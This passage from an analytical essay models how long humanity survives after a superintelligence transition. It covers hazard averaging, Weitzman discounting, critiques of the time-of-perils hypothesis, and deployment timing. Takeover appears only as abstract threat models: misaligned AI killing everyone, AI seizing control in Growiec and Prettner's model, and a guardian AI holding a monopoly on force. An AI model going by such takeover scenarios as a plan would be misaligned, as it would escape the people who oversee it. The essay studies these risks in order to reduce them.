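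Ord suggests restricting what settlements can do instead. Some could consist only of machines that collect energy. In others, people could live with simple technology or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. Stone's sequel considers a limit on how much energy or matter each settlement may own. This would work against dangers that require the output of many stars, but whoever enforced the limit would need more power than everyone else, and might cause such a disaster themselves.

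### Dangers nobody has named

Stone guesses that the post names fewer than half of the real galactic dangers, and compares asking for a complete list today to asking an ancient Roman how AI might bring down modern civilisation. As a rough test, Stone listed 100 threats to the Earth from space and counted how many of them scientists discovered in each decade. The rate of discovery seems to have peaked. This is slightly reassuring about natural threats, but it is little evidence about dangers that only a superintelligence's inventions could create.

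How much unknown dangers add to ε depends on whether they ever run out. Suppose a superintelligence completes science within a few centuries and makes ten dangerous discoveries on the way, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation. Humanity would face a total risk of about 10% during that period and no risk from new discoveries afterwards. If instead one such discovery came every thousand years without end, the hazard would stay at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

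Some people expect dangerous discoveries to run out when civilisation reaches technological maturity, meaning it has every technology that physics allows. Then no invention could surprise it and no enemy could have better weapons. But an enemy with equal weapons is still dangerous if attack is easier than defence. Stone argues that attack wins at the limits of technology, since nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour countries that took thousands of years to build. Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to win. If Finnveden is right, maturity would help much more, except against vacuum decay.

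Aliens are harder for a guardian to deal with, because it can't regulate a civilisation it has never met. Stone claims that if aliens exist, humanity has no long-term future, since one of their civilisations will eventually set off a disaster that reaches us. The Earth's survival for more than four billion years is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because nobody remains to observe the places that such a disaster has reached. But aliens might be peaceful, or find ways to cooperate on these dangers. Their possible existence strengthens the case for expanding quickly, to meet them early, while the danger from independent settlements is a reason to expand slowly.

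### Outliving the danger

Arepo treated an interstellar civilisation as permanently secure partly because it would already have outlived any technology able to destroy it. But that record of survival is far too short to show that the civilisation is safe from dangers that grow with the number of settlements. If a civilisation takes 1,000 years to settle its second star, it has seen one system go about 1,000 years without triggering a disaster. With 100,000 systems, it would face the same amount of risk again in less than four days. Some dangers may also require more energy than a civilisation could collect before becoming interstellar, so it could not yet have survived them.

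Arepo also argued that a model can ignore universes where even an interstellar civilisation is doomed, because little value is at stake there. This argument works for dangers that nobody can influence, such as a vacuum that decays by itself. If a project improves humanity's chances only in universes where the future can last, it makes sense to compare projects by what they achieve in those universes.

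A model shouldn't ignore universes where people could trigger a disaster, because the danger there depends on how they govern themselves. If vacuum decay is easy to trigger, the future might be short under 100,000 independent governments but very long under a single reliable guardian. A model that ignored such universes would assign no value to that guardian. It would also exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk compared with helping people alive now. If only one in ten possible universes were safe, that value would be about a tenth of the model's estimate.

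*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* leaves out aliens for a similar reason. Arepo sees no reason to expect their future to be better or worse than ours, so humanity's survival matters less if they would take our place. This reasoning doesn't apply to aliens who would destroy everything within reach, because they wouldn't take our place, and these aliens matter most for ε.

### More than one time of perils

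According to what Muñoz Morán calls the great filters hypothesis, humanity will face one or more "great filters", periods when the risk of extinction is unusually high, and the risk is low at all other times. The time of perils hypothesis is the version with a single filter. Muñoz Morán's examples of later filters are the death of the Sun and an encounter with powerful, unfriendly aliens.

Rethink Priorities describes the hypothesis as more general and therefore more plausible than the time of perils. This is true only because "one or more" includes one, so it isn't evidence that there will be several.

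A few extra filters reduce the value of lowering today's risk by only a limited amount. If humanity faces three more filters after the present one and has an 80% chance of surviving each, everything after the last is worth about half as much as it would be without them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In Muñoz Morán's results, a second filter usually lowers the value of reducing risk today by about a fifth. It would take 31 filters with the same 80% survival chance to reduce the value of what follows to a thousandth.

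If perils instead came every 1,000 years without end, each with an 80% chance of survival, humanity would survive four of them on average before one destroyed it. This is Ord's simple model again, with periods of 1,000 years instead of centuries. The whole future is then worth only about 4,000 years, which is too little to support the case for enormous value, even if humanity is certain to survive the present peril. The safe periods between perils don't help, because over a long time the risk is the same as under a constant hazard of about 0.022% a year.

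The case can hold even if the perils never end, provided each is less dangerous than the last. If the risks were 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving them all. A superintelligence might reduce the risks this way by learning from each peril. It would have less opportunity to learn from disasters such as vacuum decay, because a single mistake could destroy both it and humanity.

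## How much a small credence in lasting safety counts

The arguments about the four premises leave open a wide range of values for ε. The secure state might face a hazard of 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a billion. One way to handle this uncertainty is to give each possible value a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 100%) and take an average, but the result depends greatly on which quantity is averaged.

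### Average the survival, not the hazard

Suppose someone has a 10% credence that the hazard after the transition will be 1 in a million a year forever, and a 90% credence that it will be 1 in 100. Humanity would last a million years on average under the lower hazard and 100 years under the higher one. The expected duration is therefore 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 100, or about 100,000 years.

Averaging the hazards before calculating the duration gives the wrong answer. The average hazard is about 0.9% a year, and dividing 1 by it gives only 111 years, which is too short by a factor of 900. That calculation would be right for a world in which the hazard is 0.9% every year, but the person in the example is certain that no such world exists.

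The 0.9% is correct only for the first year. Each further year of survival is evidence for the lower hazard, since humanity would probably have died out early under the higher one.

| Years survived | Chance of surviving this long | Credence in the lower hazard by then | Hazard in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1 in 111 |
| 100 | 43% | 23% | 1 in 130 |
| 500 | 11% | 94% | 1 in 1,800 |
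| 1,000 | 10% | 99.96% | 1 in 205,000 |
| 2,000 | 10% | nearly 100% | 1 in 1 million |

The shortcut gives about a 0.01% chance of surviving 1,000 years, but the correct figure is 10%. The actual hazard stays constant in this example, while what a survivor should believe about it changes. As Tarsney points out in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a constant but unknown hazard therefore affects expected value in the same way as a falling one.

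### Weitzman's lowest rate

The same mathematics comes up in economics. Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present value. At 3% a year, $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today. But nobody knows what the right rate will be in several centuries, which matters for problems such as climate change and radioactive waste. Weitzman (1998) proved in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that uncertainty about the rate makes the effective rate fall over time, towards the lowest possible value.

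In the simplest case, scenario j has probability pⱼ and a constant rate rⱼ, so it multiplies a benefit t years away by e^(−rⱼt). The expected multiplier is A(t) = Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼt). The effective rate at time t, meaning the rate at which A(t) is shrinking, is

R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t)rⱼ, where wⱼ(t) = pⱼe^(−rⱼt)/A(t).

The effective rate is still an average of the rates, but the weights change over time. If r₁ is the lowest rate, the weight of any other scenario j relative to it is (pⱼ/p₁)e^(−(rⱼ − r₁)t), which shrinks towards zero. The effective rate therefore approaches r₁. Weitzman also shows that it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the current weights, so it falls fastest when the scenarios that still have substantial weight differ most in their rates.

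If the rates are hazards, e^(−rⱼt) is the chance of surviving t years in scenario j, and wⱼ(t) is the credence a survivor should have in that scenario.

Britain and France already apply the idea to money by using discount rates that decline over time, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues note in *Declining Discount Rates* (2014). But in 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if one averages the future values of investments instead of their present values, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Most economists in the debate still accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, but they disagree about why it holds. Hazards don't raise this question of which values to average, because by the ordinary rules of probability the overall chance of surviving t years is the average of the chances under each hypothesis.

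The proof requires each scenario's rate to settle down permanently, and this condition does matter for ε. Weitzman says that if low rates last for a very long time but not forever, the result holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia. A credence that safety will last 10,000 years therefore adds at most 10,000 years of safety, however low the hazard is during that time.

### How sure a critic has to be

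Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, used Weitzman's result against a forum post that discounted the whole future at a steady rate to allow for extinction. Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a very safe and stable condition, for the reasons given under the first premise. The remaining doubt reduces the expected length of the future by a constant factor of about two, rather than making the future's value decay exponentially. Shulman says a critic who denies that the future is very long in expectation would need "99%+++ credence" that civilisation won't reach such a condition.

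In the example, a 50% credence in the lower hazard gives an expected duration of about 500,000 years, a 1% credence about 10,000, and a 0.1% credence about 1,100. The two hypotheses contribute equally, with 100 years each, only when the credence falls to about 0.01%. A critic must therefore be more than 99.99% confident that the lower hazard is wrong for it to make little difference, or more than 99.99999% confident if that hazard were 1 in a billion. Shulman guesses that the long-run risk is about 1 in a million per century, and even a 50% credence in that figure gives an expected duration of about 50 million years.

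This is a powerful argument against anyone who calculates with a single best guess for ε. It is weaker against someone who asks which hazards deserve any credence, because "the lowest plausible rate" leaves open what is plausible. Two people might both claim to know nothing about ε and agree that the future will end within a billion years. One spreads credence evenly over all hazards between 0 and 1% a year. The other spreads it evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion a year, so that each tenfold range gets the same credence. The first person's expected duration is about 1,700 years, and the second's is about 53 million. The first has unintentionally given a credence of only 1 in 10,000 to hazards below 1 in a million. Ignorance can't justify either choice, so both people need arguments about what the world would be like after the transition.

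Averaging the effect of research and the duration of safety separately can also exaggerate the value of alignment work. Suppose that in the 10% case safety lasts 1,000,000 years because alignment is easy, so more research raises the chance of a good transition by only 0.01 percentage points. In the 90% case alignment is hard and research adds a full percentage point, but safety lasts only 100 years. The research is then worth 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 years plus 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 years, or about 11 years. Multiplying the average effect by the average duration would give about 900 years, because it combines the large effect from one case with the long future from the other. A small effect can still be worth more than a large one if the safety it brings lasts much longer, but each effect has to be multiplied by the duration from the same case before averaging.

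### Thorstad on small credences

In the online discussion of the 2022 version of his paper, Thorstad agrees that on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance that a strong time of perils hypothesis is true would give reducing existential risk astronomical value. A strong version is one in which the peril is short and the later risk is very low. His reply has four parts.

First, many doubts can together defeat the case for focusing on the far future, even if none does so alone. Suppose that the best long-term projects seem 10^15 times as good as the best short-term ones. A credence of 1 in 100,000 in the time of perils reduces this advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory behind the comparison and about whether the future will be good each reduce it by another factor of ten. Thorstad suggests that the time of perils alone might reduce the advantage by three to ten orders of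 magnitude, which would leave much less room for other doubts.

Such factors do multiply, provided each is estimated given the others, but a 10% credence in lasting safety reduces the estimate at this step by only a factor of ten, not 100,000. Doubt about the quality of the future could matter much more. If good and bad futures were equally likely and equally extreme, the expected value of survival would be zero. Tarsney considers this possibility but finds it hard to believe that the good and bad futures would cancel so exactly.

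Thorstad's second point is that the form of the hypothesis matters. Risk might drop by four orders of magnitude and never rise again, or it might drop but periodically return to today's level. In the example above, if 9.9% of the 10% credence in lasting safety belongs instead to a world where perils return every thousand years, which would last about 4,000 years on average, the expected duration falls from 100,000 years to about 1,500. Even so, the remaining 0.1% credence in permanent safety accounts for two-thirds of the total. Thorstad adds that permanent safety is harder to defend without appealing to superintelligent AI, since today's dangerous technologies and reckless leaders are unlikely to be the last. This part of the reply therefore has less force against the AI version.

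Third, Thorstad says that showing how small a credence would be enough is not an argument for holding that credence. This is fair, and it applies to Shulman's calculation too. But a critic who wants a credence below 1 in 10,000 also has to argue for it, because very few predictions about society over thousands of years deserve that much confidence.

Thorstad tries to supply the proof in the fourth part. He argues that the hypothesis is very unlikely before anyone offers evidence for it, because it describes a quantity that has been moderate, is now rising, and will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. He suggests that, without further argument, most people would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or perhaps in a billion.

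A commenter in the same discussion replied that the alternatives are surprising too. Humanity's long survival suggests that risk used to be low, so anyone who thinks it is high now must believe that it jumped and will either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more natural. Another commenter objected that risk might also oscillate or wander at random, and that many such paths lead to more danger later. The first commenter then accepted that this kind of reasoning might lower the credence to between 10% and 0.1%, but not to 1 in 100,000. Existential risk also differs from most quantities in nature because people are trying to reduce it. They may fail, but their efforts make a comparison with unplanned processes a poor basis for odds of a million to one.

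### Tarsney's small credences and fanaticism

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also tests how much small credences matter when comparing an existential-risk project with public health spending. If humanity settles space, the result depends on r, the yearly chance that a later event cancels the project's effect. That event could be a catastrophe or the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if it had gone extinct. With r at 1 in 1,000, the existential-risk project does about 0.0003 times as much good as public health spending. With r at 1 in a million, it does 47 million times as much.

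Tarsney then gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is 1 in a million or lower. The existential-risk project still does 47 times as much good. Adding a 1 in a million chance that settlers use the whole energy output of stars to run happy simulated minds raises the ratio to about 160 billion, even though the three assumptions have a joint probability of only 1 in a trillion. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the chance of such minds might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney considers this overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't prove it wrong.

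Small credences in lasting safety count for much less if the future can't grow. Weitzman's argument shows which hypotheses dominate the distant future, but it doesn't show how much that future is worth. If humanity stays on Earth, even perfect safety for 500 million years makes the existential-risk project only six times as good as public health. The project would then need a credence of about one in six in perfect safety to break even with public health.

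The worry about fanaticism is that tiny chances of vast value could decide everything. Tarsney measures how far a choice depends on such chances by listing each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and removing the same share of probability from both ends. The smaller the share needed to change which option is best, the more the choice depends on extreme outcomes. Removing a share of about 10^−18 might be enough to make public health the better choice on cautious assumptions, though it might take 10^−8 or more on more optimistic ones.

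Much of this smallness comes from Tarsney's tiny figure for how much $1 million raises the chance of survival, not from doubts about lasting safety. That figure assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it spent all its labour on the task. The worry is therefore greatest for small donors. If a government could raise the chance of a good transition by a percentage point and had a 10% credence in lasting safety, its action would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing a lasting future, and people buy insurance against risks of that size.

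### Other ways of deciding

People who don't maximise expected value can draw very different conclusions from the same credences. Someone who plans for the median outcome, for instance, would give little weight to the 10% credence in lasting safety, because the median survival time in that example is only 81 years, although the mean is 100,000. The median depends mainly on whether lasting safety is more likely than not, so raising the credence to 60% would raise the median to about 180,000 years.

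Someone who ignores very small probabilities has to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 10% credence in lasting safety counts in full, but the effect of a $1 million donation does not count. A large group of donors might pass the threshold together even if no member does alone, so the answer depends on how one groups the decisions.

Tarsney developed a more principled way to limit fanaticism, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This view lets people ignore some small chances, but fewer when they are very uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what they do. Tarsney thinks this background uncertainty is probably large enough to require putting existential risk first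 whenever that maximises expected value, but calls the case borderline because other reasonable estimates would reverse the result.

### Eighteen premises

In the 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard illustrates how quickly doubts about the 18 premises can compound. Six of the premises are about the present danger, five about the fall in risk, five about the value of the future, and two about the moral theory. If all 18 were necessary and independent, a 50% credence in each would give the whole case a probability of 0.00038%, and a 75% credence in each would give it a probability of 0.56%.

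If the case describes a world with an annual hazard of 1 in a million, and the hazard is otherwise 1 in 100, the first result, a credence of 0.56%, gives an expected duration of about 5,700 years. The second, 0.00038%, gives 104 years, barely more than the 100 years expected with no credence at all. Bernard doesn't endorse either number. He calls the premises placeholders and concludes only that a low credence seems reasonable and that anyone relying on this argument alone must be willing to act on probabilities below 1%.

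Most of the reduction comes from premises that are not about how long safety lasts. If the five premises about the fall in risk each had a probability of 50%, their joint probability would be 3%. At 75% each, it would be 24%. Some of the other premises could be false without making the world less safe. One is that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI. If that is false, alignment work matters less, but humanity is more likely to reach security. Another is that humanity will not meet aliens, but meeting friendly ones would do no harm. Civilisation might also become safe without AI, a possibility that the calculation leaves out.

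Bernard warns that the calculation is open to the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes a claim look improbable by dividing it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Suppose a teacher gives a student a 75% chance of passing each of ten exams. Multiplying gives a 6% chance of passing all ten. But a student who has passed nine is probably a good student and very likely to pass the tenth. Each step's probability should therefore be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps succeeded, and it will often be close to 100%. The total should also include the chances of reaching the same result by other routes.

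Listing many alternative routes to success can make it look more likely than it is, just as listing many necessary steps can make it look less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways of surviving AI, which together give a 94% chance of survival if each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed. But one fact, such as alignment being much harder than expected, could make several of them fail together.

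### Four premises

The core argument for lasting safety has only four premises, about known risks, rivals, lasting alignment and new dangers. The table applies both approaches to these premises, assuming the transition has gone well. In the correlated column, each premise has a 95% chance of being true if the world is favourable and a 5% chance if it is unfavourable. The durations are again based on a hazard of 1 in a million if all four premises hold and 1 in 100 if any fails.

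| Credence in each premise | All four, if independent | All four, if strongly correlated | Expected duration, independent | Expected duration, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | 63% | 316,000 years | 634,000 years |
| 50% | 6% | 41% | 63,000 years | 407,000 years |
| 25% | 0.4% | 18% | 4,000 years | 181,000 years |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 200 years | 45,000 years |

Correlation between the premises matters a great deal to people who doubt every one of them, and little to optimists. There are good reasons to expect some correlation. A superintelligence that can remove other risks can probably also restrain its rivals, and a civilisation that understands alignment well enough to align its first system is more likely to align the successors.

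But some of the premises may make others less likely. A more capable guardian is better at stopping rivals, but it may be harder to keep aligned, and its research may uncover new dangers. Giving it a monopoly on force helps it stop rivals but makes any change in its aims more harmful. If these effects were strong enough, the chance that all four premises hold could be lower than the figure that assumes independence. The two columns are therefore examples rather than bounds on that chance.

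The table also simplifies by treating each premise as either true or false, although a premise can fail slightly. The hazard when all four premises hold matters as much as the chance that they do. If each premise has a 50% chance of holding, the expected duration is 6.5 times longer when the premises are strongly correlated than when they are independent. Lowering the hazard when all four hold from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would multiply the expected duration by nearly a thousand.

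### When a minuscule credence swamps the rest

Muñoz Morán proves that all twenty scenarios have finite values and concludes that none with a minuscule credence will overshadow the others. But finite values guarantee only that a scenario stops mattering if its credence is low enough. In Muñoz Morán's results, the same small cut in risk is worth 4 hours with constant risk and value, but 54,600 years with a time of perils and cubic growth. A one in a million credence in the second scenario contributes about 20 days, or 120 times as much as near-certainty in the first. The first scenario would contribute more only if credence in the second were below about 1 in 100 million.

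If the secure state is absorbing and has no end date, any credence in it above zero is enough for it to dominate the expected value of the future. The same is true if some risk remains each year but the yearly risks add up to a finite total, as long as the value of each year doesn't shrink towards zero.

The average over hypotheses can be infinite even if each hypothesis has a positive hazard and a finite value. If someone's credence is spread evenly over every constant yearly hazard from 0 to 100%, the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n+1). This is the same formula as in the earlier example, so loss is certain but the expected duration is infinite. Uncertainty about discount rates can have the same effect. According to *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, even an infinitesimal probability of rates close to zero can make the expected total harm from climate change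 approach infinity.

An infinite expected duration can be misleading, because the average may grow very slowly as the time available increases. For the person who spread credence evenly between 0 and 1%, moving the end of the future from a billion years to a trillion raises the expected duration only from about 1,700 years to 2,400, though with no end date it would be infinite. The contribution from a definite credence in a truly absorbing state grows much faster, in proportion to the time available. If the future could last a trillion years, a one in a million credence in such a state would add a million years.

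## What the assumption changes about timing and priorities

People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting safety have a reason to want it soon, because humanity stays exposed to other dangers until it arrives. They also have a reason to want to delay it, because a rushed system is more likely to go wrong. Which reason is stronger depends partly on ε.

### Danger from waiting and danger from changing

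Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates state risks from step risks, which Ord calls transition risks. State risks, such as δ and ε in the three-state chain, accumulate over time, so they are a reason to hurry. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the size of a transition risk, such as 1 − q, generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes, so it favours delay only if people can use the time to make the transition safer.

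According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged today's state risks to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. This was a big part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, some 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence without accumulating much risk.

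But other new technologies also bring transition risks. McAleese puts the total risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers at about 8% this century, against 10% for AI. This is a reason to follow Bostrom's 2002 advice and develop superintelligence early. McAleese would still rather slow down the other dangerous technologies than hurry superintelligence, because hurrying leaves less time for alignment.

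The comparison assumes that aligned superintelligence is an absorbing state. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence is by definition not dangerous, and that it would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But defining it as aligned doesn't guarantee that it will stay aligned, or that nobody will build a rival.

### How long to wait

The chain shows how much depends on this. Suppose every year of civilisation counts equally, before and after the transition, and people halve α, the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving, from 1% to 0.5%.

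If ε is 1 in 1 million, the delay lowers the chance of reaching security from 0.727 to 0.667, because other catastrophes have more time to occur first. Humanity gains 76 years in the perils state but loses about 60,600 years of security. The delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of alignment from 0.80 to above about 0.873.

Now suppose that the transition leaves the other hazards unchanged, so that ε and δ are both 0.1% a year. The same delay then raises the expected duration of civilisation from 818 to 833 years, even without any gain in alignment, because superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and offers no protection against the other hazards.

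The expected number of years is q/ε if the transition is made today and 1/δ, or 1,000 in this example, if it is never made. The two are equal when ε = qδ, or 1 in 1,250 a year. If ε is higher, people do best never to build superintelligence. If it is lower, they should build it eventually, and each year of delay is worthwhile only if it improves alignment. Endless delay can therefore be a mistake even if the secure state is very far from absorbing.

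Delay reduces the chance of security less if superintelligence is close. Halving α from 10% to 5% a year lowers that chance only from 0.792 to 0.784, and raising the chance of alignment from 0.80 to 0.808 would make up the difference. With these hazards, waiting a year lowers the chance of security by about 0.08 percentage points. Anyone who accepts McAleese's estimate of one point gained per year should favour delay even if security would last forever, at least until progress slows to less than a tenth of that rate.

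Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works out when humanity should stop waiting to deploy AGI if success is final. The best time is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a good transition equals the yearly background hazard to survival. In one example, the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the transition risk is about 1%.

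Binder's model has no later hazard, but it is easy to add one. If the transition risk falls at a continuous rate λ (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(δ − ε)/(δ + λ).

An ε of 1 in 1 million gives practically the same answer as an ε of zero. If ε is half of δ, humanity should wait nearly seven years longer, until the risk is about 0.5%. If ε is as high as δ, the formula gives zero, and no launch is safe enough.

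Binder also points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they will accept larger risks. If a government saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed by war, the formula would justify a launch at a risk of almost 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then increase the danger by making the risk low enough for that government but still too high for everyone else.

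Someone who is unsure about ε should average the durations, as before. Suppose ε is either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100 a year, and q is 0.8. Building superintelligence today is then better than never building it if the credence in the lower hazard is above about 0.12%. The same averaging applies to δ, however, because humanity might become safe without superintelligence, for instance by spending more on safety as it grows richer. If someone had a 10% credence in lasting safety after a good transition, and more than about an 8% credence in equally lasting safety without superintelligence, never building it would be the better choice. The case for building superintelligence therefore holds only if it is a likelier route to safety by enough to make up for the transition risk.

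A delay may also change ε. McAleese worries that if chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime, small groups will eventually be able to build superintelligence, which would make rivals harder to restrain. But governments could also use the time to agree on how to restrain them. Halving α from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of security by about 8% of its value, so a change of about 8% in ε could offset that loss or roughly double it.

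### Alignment or other risks

What to work on also depends on the later hazard. The table shows how many expected years of civilisation each improvement adds in the chain, with α at 1% again. In the middle column, ε comes only from dangers that the improvement doesn't affect.

| Improvement | ε is 1 in 1 million a year | Transition leaves other hazards at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of alignment rises by five points | 45,500 years | 45 years |
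| Other risks halve until the transition | 34,600 years | 39 years |
| Other risks halve for good | 34,600 years | 801 years |

If the secure state is very safe, raising the chance of alignment by five percentage points adds 0.045 to the chance of reaching it, and halving all the other risks beforehand adds 0.035. These gains are close enough that the choice could depend on which takes fewer resources. If superintelligence is likely to come soon, improving alignment helps much more. With α at 10% a year, the same five points add 0.050, while halving the other risks adds only 0.004 because they have so little time to occur.

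The ranking reverses if superintelligence removes none of the other dangers. A permanent halving of those dangers is then worth almost 18 times as much as the five points of alignment, because it keeps protecting people after the transition. A pandemic defence that works for a few decades is enough for someone who expects lasting security, but anyone who doesn't has reason to look for defences that last, such as cleaner indoor air in every building. The figure of 801 years is optimistic, though, if Muñoz Morán is right that few measures keep working for more than 50 years.

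### A better future or a likelier one

The analysis so far has assumed that every secure year has the same value. If that value is w, the secure state contributes about pw/ε, where p is the chance of reaching it. Since the factors multiply, making the secure state 1% better is worth as much as a 1% relative rise in its probability, from 0.727 to about 0.735. Raising the chance of alignment by 0.8 percentage points would produce the same gain.

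*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first in a series of essays, uses the same idea to argue for working on the quality of the future. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) models the value of the future as roughly the product of "Surviving" and "Flourishing". "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided.

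In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80% but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible future would. He defends the second figure in two further essays with Fin Moorhouse. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

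That ratio depends heavily on what counts as the best feasible future. Someone who thinks a peaceful, comfortable world would already be 90% as good as possible gets the opposite result, since certain survival would add 18 points and perfect quality would add 8. Having a lot of room for improvement also doesn't make improvement easy. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing is more neglected than work on survival but probably less tractable, and claims only that the two are of roughly comparable priority.

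*The case for trying to make good futures better* says the essays changed its writer's mind "pretty dramatically" about the best thing to do; he now works for Forethought. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay on persistence, gives a more searching reply about how competition could cause drift. If several AI-run institutions or immortal rulers fought for ever, natural selection might decide which values spread.

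This objection matters because an improvement in quality counts as much as an equal relative rise in the probability of security only if the improvement lasts as long as the security does. Suppose that ε is 1 in 1 million a year, but that the effect of any improvement people make now fades by 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1% improvement then lasts about 10,000 years on average instead of a million, and is worth about a hundredth as much as a 1% relative rise in the chance of security. People can leave such improvements to their descendants unless the first decisions will hold for as long as the secure state does.

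Believing that security will last is usually a reason to move quickly once alignment progress has slowed, but it can be a reason to delay if the transition will also determine what kind of world lasts. Halving α from 1% to 0.5% would be worthwhile, even with no gain in alignment, if the extra time made the secure state permanently better by more than 9%. People might use that time to decide who should control the superintelligence or which choices to leave open.

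### What is best for people now alive

The calculations above count future generations in full. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the wider question for later work. These people have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 1 in 40 a year. Bostrom assumes that after a successful transition, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 1 in 1,400 a year.

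Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

This is the same comparison as q/ε against 1/δ, with individual death rates in place of existential hazards, but it doesn't require anything close to an absorbing state. Suppose humanity faced an existential hazard of 0.1% a year after the transition, on top of Bostrom's 0.07%. Life expectancy would be about 580 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 93%. In the chain, the same hazard made superintelligence not worth building.

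People alive today also have much less reason to wait. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's equations is when that risk reaches about 19%, compared with 1% under the background hazard in Binder's example. If the risk starts at 20%, this means waiting eight months instead of 29 years.

In Bostrom's more realistic versions of the model, the best delay is usually longer if people care less about distant years of life, or value each extra year less as life gets longer. It is shorter if they expect a much better life after superintelligence arrives, or if priority goes to the worst off, because the old and the sick are the most likely to die during a delay. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence could make a long delay attractive, because most people would live to see the end of it.

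Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the actual system and use its help. Under many of the assumptions he considers, people should reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful groups, become a permanent ban, or leave behind a powerful apparatus of control. Such an apparatus could make the secure state worse for as long as it lasts.

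In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. The analysis is weakest in counting extinction only as the early deaths of people who would have died anyway. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a small chance of very long lives, and if they had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom acknowledges that people may also care about future generations, and cites his 2003 result that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

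### A planner who discounts the future

Growiec and Prettner reach a very different limit. Their planner acts for humanity as a whole and chooses between two worlds. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over, and either everyone dies at once or consumption grows by 30% a year with no risk of extinction. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year.

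How much risk the planner will accept depends on risk aversion, which in this model also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

If risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling however wealthy people become, and in the model they are already close to it. Faster growth can then add little welfare, while extinction would remove almost all of it. Growiec and Prettner consider a value of 1.5 realistic, but warn that a few leaders with an unusual tolerance for risk may make the decision for everyone. Even at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

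Bostrom's limit is 97% and Growiec and Prettner's is 0.28% mainly because they assume different outcomes without AI. In Bostrom's model, everyone now alive will soon die without it. In Growiec and Prettner's main comparison, humanity survives forever without AI, so the secure state's safety adds no benefit and only the extra wealth counts.

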